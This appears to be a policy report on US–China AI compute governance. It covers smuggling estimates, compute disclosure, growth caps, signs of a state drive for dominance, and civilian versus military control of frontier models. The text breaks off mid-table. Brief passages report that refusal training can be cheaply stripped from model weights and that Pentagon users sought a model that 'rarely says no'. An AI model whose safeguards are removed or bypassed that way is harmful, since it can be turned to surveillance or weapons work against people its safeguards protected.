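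Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Court cases and press investigations account for nearly 300,000. The rest depends on how much smuggling goes undetected, and the paper considers detection rates from 10 to 80 percent. A single case can change such estimates substantially. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of hardware.

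A state could not hide a stock of that size from satellites if it kept all the chips at one site, but the same chips spread over twenty or thirty smaller sites would be much harder to find. One American site with about 700,000 H100-equivalents has a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's database of data centers covers an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI compute, and its analysts acknowledge that sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount.

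Even a complete count of chips would not show what they were used for. Most AI compute probably does not go to the leading developers, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, and those developers rent much of their compute under contracts that are often secret. Compute figures therefore set an upper limit on what a state could train or run, but are weak evidence of whether it is trying to dominate anyone.

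### What disclosure would add

China already publishes a national compute total. The United States does not, because private companies own most of its AI infrastructure, according to The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026). The Chinese figures show that such a total can be useful but resolves little.

China's industry ministry reported 1,590 EFLOPS of "intelligent computing" for the end of 2025, according to Xinhua's *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025* (2026). One EFLOPS is a quintillion calculations per second, which takes about a thousand H100s at the 16-bit precision China now uses for these totals, so the official figure equals about 1.6 million H100s. ChinaTalk's estimate for chips inside China is 1.4 million without smuggled chips and 1.8 million with them. The official figure falls between the two, which confirms the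 general scale but doesn't show whether Beijing is counting smuggled chips.

Official bodies also disagree with each other. The ministry put Chinese compute at 2,185 EFLOPS at the end of June 2026 (Digital China Summit, 2026), while the head of the National Institute of Data Development gave the equivalent of 2,400 (Internet Info Agency, 2026). The difference equals more than two and a half Horinger campuses. It also matters for any limit on growth, because the ministry's figure implies that Chinese compute was growing by a factor of 1.9 a year, and the institute's implies a factor of 2.3.

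Older figures are even harder to interpret. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) reported 90 EFLOPS of intelligent computing at the end of 2024, while Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, reported 788 for June 2025. This nearly ninefold difference over six months more likely reflects a change of unit or scope than real growth, since Hanso (2025), in *More Than Meets the AI*, describes an earlier Chinese target for total compute that used 32-bit precision.

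A more useful declaration would list every site above a certain size, with its location, power supply, chip types and main users, along with chips in storage, chips on order and compute rented abroad. China may be able to produce much of this already. By the spring of 2026, a state monitoring platform covered 1,370 of the country's 1,880 EFLOPS, according to CGTN (2026). The American government would need reports from relatively few companies, since Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own about 71 percent of the world's AI compute.

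A rival could check such a declaration by testing whether the chips a state has made and imported, minus those it has exported or scrapped, equal the chips at its declared sites and in storage. Satellite images would show whether each site had enough cooling and power for the chips declared there. The rival could also compare the state's trade records with those of its trading partners. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a mismatch that Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling. Rented chips may be the easiest to check, because the cloud company also has a copy of the contract. The United States could learn a lot about China's use of American cloud companies by requiring those companies to report their customers, as ChinaTalk recommends.

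Inspectors could check a state's declarations by visiting a random sample of sites. If a state declares 200 data centers and gives false figures for 20 of them, inspectors who visit 20 at random have a nearly 90 percent chance of including at least one of the false ones. Because this method cannot find sites missing from the list, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* combines an international register of chip factories, chips and data centers with national intelligence agencies that would keep searching for violations.

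A national compute total alone is a weak signal. A state seeking dominance could publish an accurate one and reveal little, because its rivals can already estimate the figure to within a factor of two or three. Publishing a list of sites open to inspection would be harder for such a state, especially if it had sites to hide. The list would also create risks for an honest state, because it would give rivals targets and might encourage them to race if it showed that they were close behind. A state could stop either kind of disclosure overnight, but rivals would notice at once, and the old list would remain useful for years because data centers do not move.

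### Defining a growth cap

Disclosure shows how much compute a state has, and a cap would limit how much it could add. One possible cap would limit a state's compute at the end of each year to 1.5 times its total a year earlier. The total would include all the H100-equivalents that the state's companies and public bodies own or rent anywhere in the world. Rented chips would count towards the renter's total, not the owner's. Otherwise American companies could free up room under their cap by renting chips to Chinese ones, and Chinese companies could grow without limit in Malaysia.

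A short-lived American export rule from January 2025 shows how such definitions can miss compute. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) explains that the rule limited many countries to imports equivalent to about 50,000 H100s each between 2025 and 2027. Chips below a performance threshold and compute from approved American cloud companies did not count toward the limit. The exempt chips included the H20, a weaker model that Nvidia had designed for China. Chinese companies had bought about 1.5 million H20s by April 2025, and according to ChinaTalk, the H20 is arguably better than the H100 at inference (running already trained models).

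The H20 also shows a weakness of measuring compute in H100-equivalents. They measure calculations per second, but inference depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its compute grew only 2.6 times. If hardware kept improving at that rate, a state that multiplied its compute by exactly 1.5 in a year could run about 2.7 times as many agents. Governments worried about automated AI research would want the cap to cover inference capacity too.

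The period over which growth is capped also matters. A limit of 3.4 times over three years allows the same total growth as 1.5 times a year, but it would let a state install everything in the first year and have the full increase two years early. An annual limit prevents this but is harder to check. Suppose rivals' estimates of a state's compute can be 20 percent too high or too low each year. A state whose compute grew exactly 1.5 times in a year could then appear to have grown it by anything from 1.0 to 2.25 times. If the state cheated and grew its compute 2.5 times a year, outside estimates might miss the excess after one year, when it would have 1.7 times the permitted amount, but they would detect it after three years, when it would have 4.6 times the permitted amount.

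In the simplest arrangement, companies would report their compute to their own government, the government would declare a national total, and rival states or an international body would check it. States would also have to agree on how to treat old chips. If scrapping chips frees up room under the cap for new ones, inspectors would need to watch the scrapping, because a state could otherwise declare chips scrapped and move them elsewhere.

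### Two states under the same cap

Suppose one state has 10 units of compute and the other has 2, and both grow at the cap of 1.5 times a year.

| Year | Stronger state | Weaker state | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 5 to 1 |
| 1 | 15 | 3 | 12 | 5 to 1 |
| 2 | 22.5 | 4.5 | 18 | 5 to 1 |
| 3 | 33.75 | 6.75 | 27 | 5 to 1 |

The stronger state can fairly say that it has not increased its relative lead. The weaker state can reply that the gap has more than tripled and that it has given up its right to catch up. Which state has the better argument depends on how compute turns into power. If power depends on the size of the largest model or the number of AI agents a state can run, the weaker state has reason to worry about the gap. The ratio is the better guide if each doubling of compute brings the same improvement. Japanese naval officers had a similar complaint about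 the Washington Naval Treaty, although it limited Japan to 60 percent of the American total, while the weaker state here is limited to only 20 percent of the stronger state's.

The cap also doesn't limit improvements in algorithms. If these let the same chips do three times as much each year, effective compute under the cap grows 4.5 times a year (1.5 × 3). After three years, the stronger state has the equivalent of 911 of its original units and the weaker one has 182. Without the cap, if hardware grew 2.5 times a year, effective compute would grow 7.5 times a year. It would then increase a hundredfold in 2.3 years, compared with 3.1 years under the cap, so the cap would delay that increase by only about nine months. The delay would be longer if algorithms improved more slowly because researchers had fewer chips to experiment on.

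Unequal progress in algorithms would be worse for the weaker state. If its algorithms improved twofold a year while the stronger state's improved threefold, the ratio of effective compute would rise from 5:1 to about 17:1 in three years, even though inspectors would still find a 5:1 ratio in chips.

### Ceilings and a cap on the leader

Governments could choose a different kind of limit. The next table shows where the same two states would be after three years if each increased its AI compute 2.5-fold a year whenever the rules allowed it.

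| Rule | Stronger state | Weaker state | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 156 | 31 | 5 to 1 |
| Both limited to 1.5 times a year | 33.75 | 6.75 | 5 to 1 |
| The same ceiling of 30 units for both | 30 | 30 | 1 to 1 |
| Only the stronger state limited to 1.5 times a year | 33.75 | 31.25 | 1.1 to 1 |

Capping every state's compute at the same growth rate restricts the leader least, so agreeing to such a cap reveals the least about the leader's aims. A state that wanted dominance, and thought a fivefold lead would be enough to get it, could sign without giving up its plan. The cap would delay the plan and give rivals more time.

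A common ceiling is a much stronger signal, because the leader gives up its whole lead in hardware. It is also simpler to check, since inspectors only need to know whether a state is above one number. But it doesn't constrain a state until the state reaches it. In the example, the stronger state would reach 30 units early in the second year and might hurry to do so. A ceiling also limits AI capabilities less each year as algorithms improve, and companies would press their governments to raise it.

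A cap on the leader alone requires nothing of the weaker state, so the leader could adopt it without negotiating. By accepting it, the leader would give up what a state seeking dominance wants most. The cap would need an end date, because in the example the weaker state would be well ahead by the fourth year. The leader would also lose ground to every other country, which might deter even a government with no interest in dominance.

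These results assume that the weaker state's compute can grow 2.5 times a year, which China might not manage. Official figures show that its compute grew 2.8 times in the year to June 2026. But *China plans to quadruple computing power for AI* reports that a new five-year plan aims for 9,800 EFLOPS by 2030, which implies growth of only about 1.4 times a year. If China kept to that plan, a shared cap of 1.5 would not restrict it. A cap on the United States alone would not let China catch up, since the ratio of American to Chinese compute would still rise slightly, from 5:1 to about 6:1. A limit on American growth might therefore be worth much less to China than access to more chips.

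### How quickly a state could break out

The fastest way for a government to get around any of these limits would be to reassign chips already in the country. Most AI compute lies outside the leading laboratories, so the government could order cloud companies to turn over chips that were serving ordinary customers and use them for a single project. This would not break the limits, because the national total would stay the same.

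Buying and installing more chips would take a few months if there were space for them. Epoch AI assumes about three months between the sale of a chip and its use, and allows three months to install servers in a finished building at Horinger. A new building takes much longer. The largest data centers go from empty land to operation in a little under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and the buildings at Horinger have taken about two years from the start of work on the shell.

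A cap that counts only chips would be easy to reverse. A state could stay within it while building data centers and power lines for twice as many chips, then install the extra chips within a quarter. Analysts who rely on quarterly sales figures and occasional satellite pictures might not notice until the chips were running. If the cap also covered data center space with power and cooling, a state that wanted to exceed it would have to start with construction, which would give its rivals a year or more of warning.

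The three kinds of limit also differ in how quickly a state could reverse them. Equal growth rates keep chip factories and builders busy, so a state could speed up by placing larger orders. Under a ceiling, construction would stop once a state reached the limit, and restarting it would probably take close to two years unless the state had kept empty buildings in reserve. A leader that capped only itself could lift the cap quickly if its chip companies were still producing at full speed for foreign customers, because it could redirect their output home, but making up the lost growth would take longer. In the example, a leader that lifted its cap after three years and then grew 2.5 times a year would need another 20 months to reach the 156 units it would have had at the three-year point without the cap.

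The United States could break out of a compute cap faster than China could. Huawei will make less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate, so a sudden Chinese expansion would depend on foreign chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that 3 million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more compute than it could produce domestically before 2028 or 2029. Washington could refuse to license that order, though it would have less control over smuggling and rentals. American companies design most of the world's AI chips and would not need Beijing's permission to expand. A Chinese government relying on an American cap would have to watch for new data center construction, because once the chips arrived it would have only weeks or months to respond.

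## Telling commercial AI investment from a state drive for dominance

A rival can't tell what a country's AI chips are for by counting them. Companies buy most of them to earn money, but a government may encourage the purchases because it wants growth, better weapons or dominance. Company accounts, budgets and official plans give some evidence of who is behind the spending, and weaker evidence of their aims.

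### Signs of a state drive

In *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, Kot (2025) argues that how easily foreigners can tell civilian AI from military AI depends on the country as well as the technology. Telling them apart is harder when a government controls its companies closely and when civilian and defence industries overlap. Kot lists signs outsiders can look for, such as state ownership, subsidies, cheap loans, executives with government or military backgrounds, and "golden shares", which give a government a veto over company decisions.

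| Question | Commercial investment | State drive |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Shareholders, private lenders and customers | Government budgets, state funds and state banks |
| Who chooses the projects? | Managers looking for sales | Officials with strategic goals |
| Who gets first use? | Paying customers | Armed forces and intelligence agencies |
| Does spending follow revenue? | Companies cut back when sales disappoint | Spending continues despite losses |
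| Who bears the risk? | Investors | The state, through guarantees or free land and power |

A government can use a guarantee to direct private investment toward its own purposes without the guarantee appearing in that year's spending. Suppose a data center would cost $10 billion and has an even chance of earning $18 billion or nothing. Investors expect to get $9 billion back, so they refuse. If the government promises them $4 billion should the project fail, they expect $11 billion and build it before the government has spent anything.

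Heavy state involvement does not prove that a state wants dominance. A government might subsidise AI to help factories cope with an ageing workforce, while a wholly private company might build a system that gave its country a decisive advantage. How a government first uses the most capable models is probably the best guide to its aims, because a government that only wants growth has little reason to reserve them for its armed forces.

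### American money

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion on capital investments in 2026. In the third quarter they spent over $210 billion, 84 percent more than a year earlier. These totals include some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

Direct government spending appears far smaller. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the US Department of Defense requested about $1.8 billion for AI in 2024, up from $800 million in 2021. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four companies invested about $250 billion in 2024, roughly 140 times as much. The Pentagon's request excludes civilian agencies and may not count AI within larger or secret weapons programmes. But even ten times the Pentagon's request would be less than 3 percent of what the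 four companies are investing in 2026.

It is less clear whether the spending follows revenue. Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, both reported strong growth in their cloud businesses in October (Miller, 2026, *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*). But investment by the four companies has nearly tripled in two years, and investors are still waiting for the returns (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*). Companies often build ahead of demand, so spending before the returns arrive does not point to a state drive. It would be more suspicious if they kept building after sales had fallen short. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion in October, but it blamed late deliveries of capacity from other firms, so the cut does not show how it would respond to weak demand.

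The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supports AI investment by calling for faster approval of AI infrastructure and fewer regulations. These measures make building cheaper, but investors still lose their money if nobody buys the service. A federal guarantee against losses would be stronger evidence of a state drive for dominance, as would an "AGI Manhattan project", which some commissions and think tanks have urged on the government, according to The Wire China.

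American armed forces do not always get the best models first. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* cites reports that they planned recent operations involving Iran with a 20-month-old version of Anthropic's Claude. Newer models existed, but certifying one for classified work can take more than a year. This delay is hard to reconcile with a programme that puts military use first. But it is weak evidence about systems that companies keep for their own research, since developers normally use their models first.

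### Chinese money

Chinese AI companies have much less to spend than American ones. Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer now called Z.ai, had raised about $2 billion by the spring of 2026, including from its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, according to Transformer. Chinese developers also have paying customers. Z.ai earns over 60 percent of its revenue from models that businesses run on their own premises, and its competitor MiniMax earns roughly 70 percent from selling access to its models abroad, according to Graylin.

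The Chinese state's contribution is much harder to measure because its money reaches companies in many forms. In a hypothetical data center project costing 1 billion yuan, shareholders put up 400 million, 30 percent of it from a provincial government's fund, and a state-owned bank lends the other 600 million at two percentage points below the market rate. An analyst who counts only the discount on the loan would record 12 million yuan of state support in the first year. Counting the fund's stake instead gives 120 million, and adding the whole loan to the stake gives 720 million. If the main customer is a state-owned telephone company, some of the revenue is public money too.

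An estimate of AI spending is of little use if it doesn't say which kinds of spending it includes. Alexandr Wang, then head of the American company Scale AI, warned a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale AI won several Pentagon contracts during those years, so Wang also had a commercial reason to give this warning.

American state involvement is not easy to measure either. Kot cites research that finds public and private institutions are more closely mixed in American defence innovation than in Chinese defence innovation, although Washington treats China's policy of "military-civil fusion" as unusual and threatening.

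Beijing influences what companies work on. According to Graylin, it has pushed some leading developers to adapt their models to Chinese chips before releasing them. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that Beijing also limited imports of Nvidia's H200 chips after Washington relaxed its controls on them, even though Chinese developers are short of computing power. A government in a hurry to build AGI would probably have let them buy the chips. But a more patient government might have imposed the same limits to end its reliance on American suppliers before making a bid for dominance.

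### What the two governments say

The AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title, and its first line describes a race for "global dominance" in AI. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai complained that this line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

David Sacks, who served as the White House's "AI czar", described the goal in commercial terms, saying that winning the race means "the world runs on the American technology stack". A government secretly planning to subjugate its rivals would also have little reason to advertise it in a title like "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan". But that document also calls for more government purchases of AI, especially by the Department of Defense, so a Chinese reader could reasonably suspect that the US has more than sales in mind.

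Companies supplied much of this language. In its comments on the plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every policy proposal, according to Transformer. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes OpenAI's warning about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". OpenAI was also asking for faster data center construction and looser copyright rules, which it had commercial reasons to want.

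Chinese plans use milder language. The AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through the economy. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Even that wording is ambiguous, because the Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence".

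A state can use mild language to describe ambitious aims. China's 2017 national AI plan set the goal of becoming a world leader by 2030. It also made integrating military and civilian AI work one of its six main tasks, according to *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a study of 140 Chinese articles.

### Is China pursuing AGI?

In *Superpowers and AGI*, CNAS considered this question using four interpretations of what is happening in China. It found some truth in each and concluded that China's approach is a messy, still-developing mix. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but China's AI community does not treat it as a guiding goal the way Silicon Valley does, and may never do so.

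The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* calls AGI a top-priority project of the Chinese Communist Party. Part of its evidence is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 with backing from the city government and the science ministry.

Transformer argues that the idea of a Chinese race to AGI rests on misconceptions. It points out that Beijing has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a large state-led AGI project would need. The Beijing institute's director, Zhu Songchun, doubts that scaling up language models will lead to AGI and thinks AGI must be able to act in the physical world. The institute is therefore good evidence that the Chinese state is interested in AGI, but it does little to show that the state is racing to build it with the approach American companies have chosen.

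CNAS's mixed verdict fits this evidence best. Even so, CNAS advises Washington in the same report to rehearse when and how it might stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. A Chinese official who read that advice might well conclude that AGI deserved a higher priority.

### How rivals interpret private companies

Chinese military researchers saw Google DeepMind's abilities as part of American state power, according to Xiao's *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI* (2025). Xiao assembled more than 11,000 Chinese military publications and examined what changed after DeepMind released AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, in 2016. To estimate what would have happened without the release, Xiao used the synthetic control method, which combines comparison cases that had followed a similar path beforehand. The release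 led to a significant increase in the Chinese military's publications on AI, and Xiao's qualitative analysis confirmed that its researchers used DeepMind's abilities as a signal of American AI power.

AlphaGo was a plainly civilian system, built by a London company with an American owner. Yet the most cited of the 140 articles in *The US Factor* explains how AlphaGo worked and what an army could do with the same methods. Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defence University, who co-wrote that article, warned elsewhere that an army that fell behind in this field might never catch up, "because war may not give you time".

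AlphaGo probably did not cause all of this alarm. In late 2014 the Pentagon announced its "Third Offset" strategy, which many Chinese strategists took as a plan to use AI to preserve America's military advantage. The White House then published two AI strategy papers in 2016. Xiao's estimate may include some of the reaction to these. The 140 articles are also limited evidence of what China's leaders thought, because they are public and mostly written by people who favour military AI.

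Chinese commentators connect American companies with the state. An article in China-US Focus presents Stargate, a private venture to build data centers, as the cornerstone of a federal order on AI infrastructure. The US government draws similar conclusions about Chinese companies. According to Kot, it once allowed exports for civilian use and refused those that would directly strengthen the Chinese military. It moved to restricting exports to the whole country as it found Chinese companies' ties to the state and the army harder to judge.

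*Decoding Intentions* (October 2023), a brief from the Georgetown University research center CSET, explains why a company's signals may not reflect its government's intentions. The two can have different interests and may see the cost of a signal differently. Suppose an American developer delays a model for six months of safety tests and loses $1 billion in sales. Foreign governments learn that this company takes safety seriously. They learn much less about the president, who gave up nothing and could ask another company for a similar model.

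Alarming statements by company leaders can mislead foreign governments about a state's intentions. According to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. A foreign intelligence service that heard of the conversation might have mistaken it for American policy. CSET thinks commitments become more credible when public officials and company leaders send compatible messages, though officials can still misread them if they don't understand the technology.

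### Whether private ownership reassures

Companies need customers, and their shareholders gain nothing obvious from the subjugation of another country. On this view, a rival state should worry less about AI held by private companies than about AI held by a government laboratory.

Patell and Guest give three reasons to doubt that commercial AI investment shows a state is not seeking dominance. A government can buy what independent companies build, it may later form closer ties with them, and its rivals may assume that close ties already exist. Buying is easy. In CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, nearly three-quarters of the 338 suppliers of AI to China's military reported no state ownership.

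A government can also commandeer commercial resources instead of buying them. Graylin stresses that Chinese developers compete fiercely with each other, but concedes that the state can still direct them when it sees critical national interests at stake. Kot gives an older example of how quickly civilian goods can lose their protection. The 1909 Declaration of London separated goods used only for war from those with peaceful uses, to limit what navies could seize. Governments abandoned these distinctions as soon as the world wars began, because trade in any goods could free up resources for the fighting.

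Private ownership is also weak evidence of restraint, because a government that wanted dominance would give up little by allowing it. That government would let investors spend over $700 billion a year on data centers that it could later use. A restrained government would allow the same spending, so a rival learns almost nothing from it.

Private ownership of AI chips may make a government takeover of them easier to notice. If a government diverted a large share of the chips that serve paying customers, those customers would face shortages, and the lost sales would show up in company accounts unless the government replaced the revenue. A rival might then have weeks or months to respond. A government could lengthen that warning by passing a law that requires a public vote of the legislature before it takes over commercial computing power. If obeyed, the law would be a small burden on a restrained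 government and would slow down one that was planning a sudden bid for dominance.

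## Civilian and military control of frontier AI

A state could try to reassure its rivals by keeping frontier AI under civilian control. Companies or civilian agencies, rather than the armed forces or intelligence services, would train the most capable models and decide how to use them. In both the United States and China, companies build the leading models and the military is one of their customers. How much this reassures a rival depends on what the military can get from those companies and how quickly.

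### What the American military buys

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The office describes this as a "commercial-first approach" (CDAO 2025). The contracts are worth at most $800 million in total over two years, which is very little compared with private investment in AI. The armed forces can use frontier AI even though they are not financing it.

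The contracts cover more than software. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), which draws on more than 400 pages the outlet obtained by suing the government, reports that all four companies agreed to brief the Pentagon on how their models perform and where the technology is heading. The Pentagon can also brief the companies on its missions and the threats it faces, to inform what they develop and release. This would probably worry a rival more than the software sales do, because military needs could influence a civilian model before any soldier uses it. A February 2026 amendment also lets OpenAI place its engineers with American combatant commands.

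Eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, have since agreed to put their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026). By May 2026 more than 1.3 million Pentagon personnel had used GenAI.mil, the department's portal for less sensitive work.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was the first of these companies to have its models on classified networks. In early 2026 it refused to sign a further agreement that did not bar the use of its model, Claude, for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use the model for "all lawful purposes". In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, a label the government normally reserves for foreign adversaries.

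The courts have split. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety and blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on the company, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) held that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company favoured regulation. The judges also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider. In November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is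 Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case.

A rival could take some comfort from the fact that a private company turned down its own country's military and then won a case against it. The Pentagon also penalized the company by no longer using its product, rather than seizing it.

But the military soon found other suppliers. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The work on Maven, a system that helps commanders find targets, had moved months earlier. One company's refusal therefore constrains a government only if the other leading companies refuse too. Anthropic claims the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, which gives the others a reason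 not to refuse.

Anthropic's terms would have done little to reassure China even if the Pentagon had accepted them. A ban on domestic surveillance protects Americans, and a ban on autonomous weapons would still let the military use Claude for cyber operations, weapons research and developing better AI. American forces also reportedly used Claude to help identify targets in Iran in March, despite Hegseth's ban.

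The released contracts show how hard it is to establish what a military has bought. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that one document contains a Pentagon request for an OpenAI model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that this was a draft, that it rejected the clause, and that the final contract omits it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. A foreign government reading the same papers probably could not determine whether the final contract included the clause, since a journalist with a court case and a cooperative lawyer could not.

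### A civilian mission and a military command

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The order directs the Energy Department to combine the supercomputers and scientific data of its national laboratories into a single platform for research with AI. The department's civilian status is a poor signal of restraint because, like the civilian atomic commission of 1946, it also works on weapons. It designs and maintains American nuclear warheads, and the order lists national security among the mission's purposes and compares its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project.

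The planned Autonomous Warfare Command is openly military. Hegseth announced it on September 30, 2026, as the armed forces' twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). A Pentagon memo dated November 30 sets January 7 as the deadline for sending the president a nominee to lead the command and October 1, 2027, as the target date for it to begin operating (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

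The command's mission is to build and field large numbers of cheap drones, and the memo's description of it does not mention training frontier models. The memo is therefore good evidence that the United States wants more automated forces, but weak evidence that it wants a decisive strategic advantage. A rival might learn more from the plan for dealing with Congress. A new combatant command needs legislation, but according to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not legislate. A law meant to keep frontier AI in civilian hands would reassure rivals less if officials could work around it in the same way.

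### Who controls frontier AI in China

Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek also build models mainly for civilian customers. But the Communist Party controls both the Chinese army, through a commission that Xi Jinping chairs, and the ministries that would run any civilian AI agency. Moving a model from the army to a ministry would change who manages it but not who can give the final order. An American president also commands both civilian departments and the armed forces, but Congress and the courts can obstruct him in ways that have no Chinese equivalent.

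Military-civil fusion, China's policy of sharing technology, people and money between its civilian and defence sectors, blurs the boundary further, as does Chinese law. The 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges organisations to support state intelligence work, and companies must allow the party to set up branches inside them. The state can also hold the "golden shares" that Kot describes.

None of this proves that the army controls a particular model. The procurement records that CSET studied show that the army, like the Pentagon, buys from private companies. The records include only purchases that the army chose to publish, and they cannot show whether a supplier could refuse. Anthropic's refusal became public through contracts, lawsuits and angry statements, whereas a Chinese company that disliked the army's terms would probably have to object in private, if at all.

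Washington would therefore have more trouble confirming civilian control in China than Beijing would have in the United States. But Beijing can also see how readily most American companies work with the military, so American civilian control should not necessarily reassure it.

### The case for civilian control

Civilian control could reassure a rival in several ways, most simply by making spending visible. If a civilian body pays for frontier AI from its own published budget, outsiders can see how much it spends and notice if the armed forces start to contribute. This works only if there is no second, secret budget. The Pentagon protects its most sensitive work in special access programs, and for some of these it may brief only a handful of legislators and their staff. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could bar this extra secrecy for weapons derived from AI. They concede that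 the reform might itself alarm rivals, who could take it as a sign that such weapons were on the way. Ordinary programs can be obscure too. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, finds that even basic facts about the Pentagon's AI systems are often hidden from Congress and the public.

Publishing AI research openly would hurt a state seeking dominance more than one that isn't, since rivals could use the results to catch up. But companies also keep their best methods secret to protect their profits, so a rival cannot treat secrecy as a sign of military work. A state could also publish a great deal while withholding its few most important results.

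Outside oversight has a better record. The public knows what the Pentagon asked of Anthropic and OpenAI only because of lawsuits and judges. But the section on system oversight in OpenAI's February amendment is entirely redacted, and the released documents for Google and xAI contain no such section.

The effect of a required delay before military use depends on the size of the lead. Suppose American models are six months ahead of Chinese ones, and American forces must wait twelve months after a model's commercial release before using it. If Chinese forces do not wait, their models will be six months ahead of those American forces use. With a three-month delay, American forces would keep half of the lead. A state that wanted military dominance would sacrifice a lot by accepting the twelve-month delay. So might an honest state that feared attack, which is the problem Yoder describes.

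Some delay in government use of AI already exists without any law requiring it. One American official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems, partly because of restrictions on the military's portal. The Pentagon is trying to remove this delay, so a rival should not treat it as a sign of restraint.

### How a civilian model changes hands

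The same model can write software for a bank and look for weaknesses in a foreign military network, without a separate military version. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which an ordinary 10-gigabit connection can transfer in about 13 minutes. Installing it on a secure network could take days if officials waived the usual checks. Replacing Claude across classified systems took about six months, but those systems were in daily use and the Pentagon had to choose and connect new suppliers. A government that had prepared in advance could move much faster.

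Safeguards trained into a model might not survive a transfer from civilian to military control. Patell and Guest point out that anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests. A rival would therefore need to know how the model behaves now, as well as how it behaved when inspectors tested it.

The armed forces might not need access to a frontier model to benefit from it. If a civilian laboratory used AI to invent a much better undersea sensor, the navy could buy the sensor without acquiring the AI. Patell and Guest raise this problem for promises about how AI will be used, and it is just as serious for civilian control. Keeping every such invention from the military would mean restricting much of ordinary science.

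Emergency powers can also override the separation between civilian and military control. Under the Defense Production Act, the American president can make companies accept contracts needed for national defence and can allocate materials and services. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests that the government might use these powers to monopolise computing power, effectively banning frontier training outside its own project, though how far the courts or Congress would permit this is disputed. China's 2010 mobilisation law similarly allows the state to requisition civilian resources for defence. Civilian control in either country would therefore be least reliable during a crisis, when a rival would most need to depend on it.

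Civilian control still has some value as a signal despite these objections. Officials who took over a laboratory would disrupt service to paying customers and have to persuade or compel engineers who had not signed up for military work, which a rival might notice. But a rival might see nothing if the military only took a copy of the model.

### Comparing designs

A government could go further than either country has and build the separation into its institutions. Four designs illustrate the choices.

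| Design | Can rivals observe it? | Does it cost a dominance-seeker more? | How fast could the state undo it? |
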